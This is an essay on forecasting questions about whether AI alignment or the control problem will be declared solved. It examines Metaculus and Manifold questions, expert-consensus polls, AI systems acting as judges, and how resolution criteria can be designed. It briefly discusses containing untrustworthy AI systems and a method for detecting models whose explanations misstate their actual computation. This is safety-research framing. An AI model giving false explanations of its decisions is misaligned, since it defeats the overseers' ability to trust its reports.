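OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time. In May 2024, less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and the company dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

The four years end in July 2027. On the day OpenAI announced the goal, NMorrison (2023) posted the question *Will OpenAI announce that it has solved the core technical challenges* on the forecasting website Metaculus, with a deadline of 30 June 2027. The forecast was 1% in September 2025, based on 215 people's predictions, and was still 1% in June 2026.

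The question's title leaves out the part about convincing anyone. OpenAI could announce a solution that no outside researcher accepts, or find a real one and describe it more cautiously. The 1% forecast is about what the company will announce, which is easy to check but only loosely related to whether alignment is solved.

### Solved before what?

An undated copy of Metaculus' *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* shows a median probability of 1% and a mean of 4.5% from 212 forecasters. The forecast was 10% in April 2022, according to Metaculus' essay *AI safety and timelines*.

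In the essay, the control problem includes alignment and other approaches, such as constraining what an AI system can do. A company that could reliably contain an untrustworthy system might have solved the control problem without solving alignment. A yes to whether the control problem is solved should therefore be more likely than a yes for alignment alone.

Metaculus' *When will the first AGI be first developed and demonstrated?* defines the site's less demanding version of AGI as a single system that passes several tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person. The tests include a Turing test, in which the system has to pass for human in conversation, and playing Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game. A commenter under Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it partly because of the Montezuma's Revenge requirement.

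None of these tests measures whether a system is dangerous. If researchers solved the control problem a year after a system passed them all, but ten years before anyone built superintelligence, the question would still resolve as no. So the 1% is not the chance that somebody solves the problem in time.

It is also unclear why the forecast fell from 10%. In April 2022 forecasters expected weak AGI to arrive in 2037, but they later moved that date to October 2025. Having twelve fewer years would lower the chance of finding a solution before weak AGI, even if nobody had become more pessimistic about the research.

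### When half of leading researchers agree

In July 2020 the research organisation Ought ran a contest about a question from Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Shah asked when a majority of leading AGI researchers would agree with safety concerns, because he thinks companies won't pay for safer methods, and governments won't regulate, until prestigious researchers accept that a risk is real. Researchers also have to agree that a problem exists before they can agree that someone has solved it.

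Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most-cited in academia. For each person he would answer yes or no to three questions:

1. Is this person's work related to AGI?
2. Do they broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Do they agree that at least one concern is unsolved, and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until it is solved?

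He would then divide the number of people who answered yes to three questions by the number who answered yes to the first. The threshold is 50%.

Researchers who don't understand the concerns therefore count against agreement. Suppose 1,000 of the 2,000 do work related to AGI, 450 of those understand the concerns, and 440 of the 450 agree. The result is 44%, below the threshold, even though 98% of those who understand the concerns share them.

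The fraction is easy to misread. Jacob Pfau, one of the contestants, at first thought it covered only researchers who understood the concerns. He went through the 20 most-cited AI researchers, judged that about nine might qualify, and guessed that seven of those would agree. He gave a 65% chance of reaching the threshold within a couple of years. After he noticed the mistake, he put the current fraction at about a third.

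Under the third test, the fraction might never reach 50% if researchers solved every safety concern before a majority had formed, because they would no longer say that a concern was unsolved. It would also stay below 50% if nobody ever took the concerns seriously. Shah's rules put both cases under "after 2100", along with the case in which AI kills everyone before the fraction reaches 50%. His final forecast for that category was 40%. Because this figure includes some of the best possible futures, it overstates the chance that researchers fail to see the danger.

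If one person's judgement settles a question, forecasters do well by studying that person. Contestants, for example, could win $200 by predicting Shah's final forecast. The winner, Ethan Perez, took Shah's initial forecast, assumed Shah wouldn't change it much, and adjusted it according to the number of comments on each side and their votes. This was a sensible way to predict Shah, but it required no new information about AI researchers.

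### Three AI systems as the jury

On Manifold, people bet play money on questions that other users write. One question, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts on how to safely increase AI capabilities?*, leaves much of the judging to AI. Its creator plans to wait until a year after AGI arrives, then ask three leading AI systems whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for making further AI development safe. An undated copy shows a 35% chance of yes, from about ten traders.

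The instructions for the AI systems are unusually careful, but several clauses leave a lot to the judge:

| Clause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| At least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed | Whether a "developer" is a company or a person. With six companies, one refusal is enough for a no |
| At least two-thirds of well-informed people think the plan's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and see little reason to expect that delay would reduce the danger | Who is well informed, and how anyone would find out what they think |
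| The plan is as specific as the Apollo programme was two years before the Moon landing | Which features of Apollo to compare it with |
| The verdict reflects the beliefs of AI systems as well as people | How much an AI system's approval is worth when the plan is about controlling AI |
| The question is void if no AGI exists by 2050 | Nothing, but the 35% then applies only if AGI arrives |

The author has promised not to bet, and will also read discussions among human experts and check that forecasts of catastrophe have fallen. These are good precautions, but they give the author the final say if the AI systems and the human experts seem to disagree.

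Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models from 33 developers the general ESPAI question about extinction or similar disempowerment, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers who took the 2023 survey.

The models' agreement shouldn't be counted as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much of the same text, probably including the published surveys. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus on AI risk that doesn't exist among people. A jury of AI systems that has to decide whether people agree could easily report such a false consensus.

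Using three AI judges instead of one, like using two monitors in the earlier example, helps only if their mistakes differ. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% when they all make the same errors.

Kauk put every query to each model five times. Only about half the variation among single answers reflected lasting differences between the models and their settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs made the answers much more reliable, so the Manifold question's author should ask each system several times.

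Kauk asked the models for their own estimate, without web access, whereas the jury would look up what other people think. A test closer to the jury's task would be to give the systems only the news and papers from before a past survey was published and have them predict its results. If they consistently predicted more agreement than the survey found, they would be unsuitable judges.

### One word, many forecasts

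A further question on Manifold asks whether a majority of AI researchers will believe that alignment is solved, provided that there is no AI takeoff, meaning a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, before 2030. It stood at 34% in January 2025. The forecasts for "solved" and its near-synonyms therefore differ greatly:

| Question | What it depends on | Deadline or condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
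| Metaculus on the control problem | A solution to alignment or control | Before weak AGI | 1% |
| NMorrison on OpenAI | An announcement by the company | 30 June 2027 | 1% |
| Manifold on AI researchers | What a majority of them believe | No AI takeoff before 2030 | 34% |
| Manifold on a safe plan | Agreement as judged by AI systems and the author | A year after AGI, if AGI arrives by 2050 | 35% |

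These figures are compatible because each question has its own event, deadline and group of forecasters. But a journalist could accurately report that forecasters give alignment either a 1% or a 34% chance of being solved.

Asking for a percentage instead of a yes or no avoids having to define "solved". In Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025), forecasters predict what share of the experts will think the techniques of that time are good enough. The median forecast was 30.6% in July 2025, 40.6% that September and 19.8% in June 2026. The number of forecasters rose only from 33 to 37 over that time, so a few people could have caused much of the change. The question also depends on somebody running a survey in 2029.

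### Repairing a question, and what each repair costs

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list written for the funder Open Philanthropy, proposes a "resolution council", a group that gives its best judgement when no other source, such as a survey, can settle a question. One question asks whether at least 85% of alignment researchers will consider alignment solved by 2028, 2033, 2037 or 2042. The council would estimate the share, probably with the help of future surveys like ESPAI.

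A council ensures that somebody answers the question. It can also handle events the question's writer didn't foresee, such as a new research method that makes the old terms obsolete. But forecasters then have to predict the council's judgment, as Shah's contestants had to predict his, and whoever picks the members has a lot of influence. This is a form of intersubjective resolution in which the judges report other people's opinions as well as their own. If the council thinks that 85% of researchers consider alignment solved and the true share is 60%, the procedure will not reveal the error.

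Naming the judges in advance makes it harder to choose them for the answer they will give. Under the Manifold question on weak AGI, another commenter rejected a rule that "industry experts" would decide, saying such experts are biased. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?* leaves the verdict to Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had made opposing predictions about AI progress. A verdict that both accept is more convincing than one from two allies. But they could disagree indefinitely, and either might lose interest or die. Commenters on that question still argued about what the two would decide if a model built after the contest solved problems it had not been trained on.

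A rule based on a poll has to specify who may vote. Polling only current alignment researchers would exclude people who left the field because they think the problem is nearly solved. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative work. If everyone who agreed with him also quit, almost none of the remaining researchers would say alignment was solved. Including people who left in the past ten years would remove most of this bias.

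Requiring a supermajority guards against a verdict that depends on a few votes, but it also lets a small group block one. At an 85% threshold, 16 dissenters out of 100 can do so, whether they have found a flaw or reject the question. Klainerman, for example, regards making AI systems reliable as a practical engineering challenge, but thinks it absurd to expect a machine to resolve humanity's moral disagreements. If someone with this view had to say whether alignment was solved, neither yes nor no would describe what they think. Adding the option "this question can't be answered as written" to the ballot would separate these people from those who think a method fails.

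Every question also needs an expiry date, or it could stay open forever. In Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, traders bet on whether the median respondent in the next edition of ESPAI would put that probability above 5%. They disagreed about which edition was next, and the deadline had to move while they waited for results. AI Impacts took almost two years to publish its 2024 survey, so a fixed deadline could have forced a verdict before the data was available. The 5% threshold was also awkward because many respondents give exactly that number.

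Some writers tie the deadline to an event instead of a date. One question on Open Philanthropy's list is how many alignment researchers will consider alignment solved at the end of the first year in which AI companies' revenues reach 0.2%, 2% or 20% of American GDP. This is a good way to measure whether safety keeps pace with the industry. But the list's example counts the entire revenues of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which already came to about 3% of GDP in 2023, so the 0.2% and 2% deadlines had passed before anyone could make a forecast.

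will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?*, counts from AGI in the other direction. Forecasters gave it an 11% chance. A question like this allows for solutions that arrive with the help of advanced AI, but it can't warn anyone before AGI exists.

Finally, a reopening clause lets people withdraw a verdict when new evidence appears, as mathematicians did with Kempe's proof. In AI safety, each new generation of models could provide such evidence. But bettors need a final result, and a company that has built a product around a "solved" problem needs to know how long the verdict will last. One way to satisfy both is to make the bet payouts final but give the verdict an expiry date.

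### How much a yes would mean

Forecasts about expert verdicts combine several probabilities that a reader may want to separate. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of finding a real solution to a safety problem by the deadline, and there is a 60% chance that someone holds the required poll regardless. If the poll is held, the chance that the experts declare the problem solved is 50% if there is a real solution and 5% if there isn't. If no poll is held, the question resolves as no.

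In 1,000 such cases, one would expect:

| | Real solution | No real solution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Someone holds a poll | 180 | 420 | 600 |
| The poll says "solved" | 90 | 21 | 111 |

The forecast for the question should therefore be about 11%, although the chance of a real solution is 30%. If the question resolves as yes, the chance that the solution is real is 90/111, or about 81%.

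A no is much less informative than a yes. Of the 889 cases that end in a no, 210 have a real solution, so a no lowers the chance of a real solution only from 30% to about 24%. In 400 of the 889, nobody held a poll. If the question were voided in those cases, the chance of a yes would be 111/600, or 18.5%, and a no would lower the chance of a real solution to about 18%.

The chance that a poll is held can affect the forecast more than anything about the research. If it were 5% instead of 60%, the same beliefs about the solution would give about a 1% chance of a yes. Forecasters could give a probability as low as those for the control problem and OpenAI and still believe that success has a 30% chance, if they think the formal conditions for a yes are unlikely to be met. Readers can't tell from the forecast alone whether forecasters doubt the research or the conditions.

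A worse poll can also raise the forecast. If the poll wrongly returns "solved" 15% of the time instead of 5%, the forecast rises from 11% to about 15%, while the chance that a yes is correct drops from 81% to 59%. Someone watching only the forecast might mistake judges becoming easier to fool for progress in alignment research.

### A model question

A question about alignment as a whole would be too vague for any of these repairs to save it. It is more promising to start with a narrower problem, such as the method described earlier for checking a model's explanations. A question about it might read as follows:

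1. By 31 December 2035, someone publishes a method that tells whether a model's explanation of a decision matches the computation that produced it.
2. Two outside teams each test the method on 3,000 cases that the inventors haven't seen. In half of them the explanation is false. The cases involve at least one of the three most capable models on sale, and the method makes no more than 20 errors in each test.
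3. Anyone may try to break the method for a year after the tests. If both teams can reproduce a type of case in which it is wrong more than 1% of the time, the question resolves as no.
4. An independent body draws 60 people by lot from everyone who has published at least two peer-reviewed papers on the subject in the previous ten years, including those who have left the field. It excludes employees of the company that invented the method and people who own shares in it.
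5. The panel answers: "Does the method achieve this error rate on the models tested?" The options are yes, no, and "can't be answered as written". At least 40 yeses settle the question as yes.
6. The question is void if fewer than 45 people reply and there are not 40 yeses, if more than 20 choose the last option, if no developer gives access to a model that qualifies, or if the vote hasn't finished by 31 December 2037. In all other cases it resolves as no.
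7. Three named people settle disputes about whether everyone followed these steps. They have no say on whether the method works.
8. A yes expires after three years. If both teams reproduce a failure before then, the panel votes again, but the bets stay settled.

The limit of 20 errors leaves a margin for luck, because a method that makes 20 errors in 3,000 independent cases has a 95% upper bound on its error rate of just under 1%. The rule requires 40 yeses from the whole panel, not a share of those who reply, so non-response makes a yes harder to reach and can't produce a false majority.

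The question could still become void if experts disagree about what it means. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's low income as the reason, but the decision depended on the applicant's postcode, which the model uses as a sign of income. Panellists would disagree about whether that explanation is true. If cases like this were common, more than 20 people might reasonably say that the question can't be answered as written.

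Experts might also object to the test cases. The outside teams need to know the real reason for each decision, and the surest way is to train models to decide for a known reason and then give a false one. A false explanation that develops on its own may be harder to detect. An expert who thinks so could accept all the results and still not know how to vote, because it's unclear from the question whether tests on models trained this way are enough. The question's writer could add that they are, but a yes vote would then be weaker evidence that the problem is solved.

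The developers of the most capable models might also refuse to let outsiders look inside them, perhaps for good security reasons. The question would then be void, even if the method worked perfectly on everything the teams could test.

Disagreements about values can't void the question, since nobody on the panel has to say whether one error in 100 is acceptable or whether a company may release a model that passes. For the same reason, a yes settles only a small part of what a government needs to know. An official applying the condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* would need answers to many such questions, and would first have to get experts to agree on which ones.
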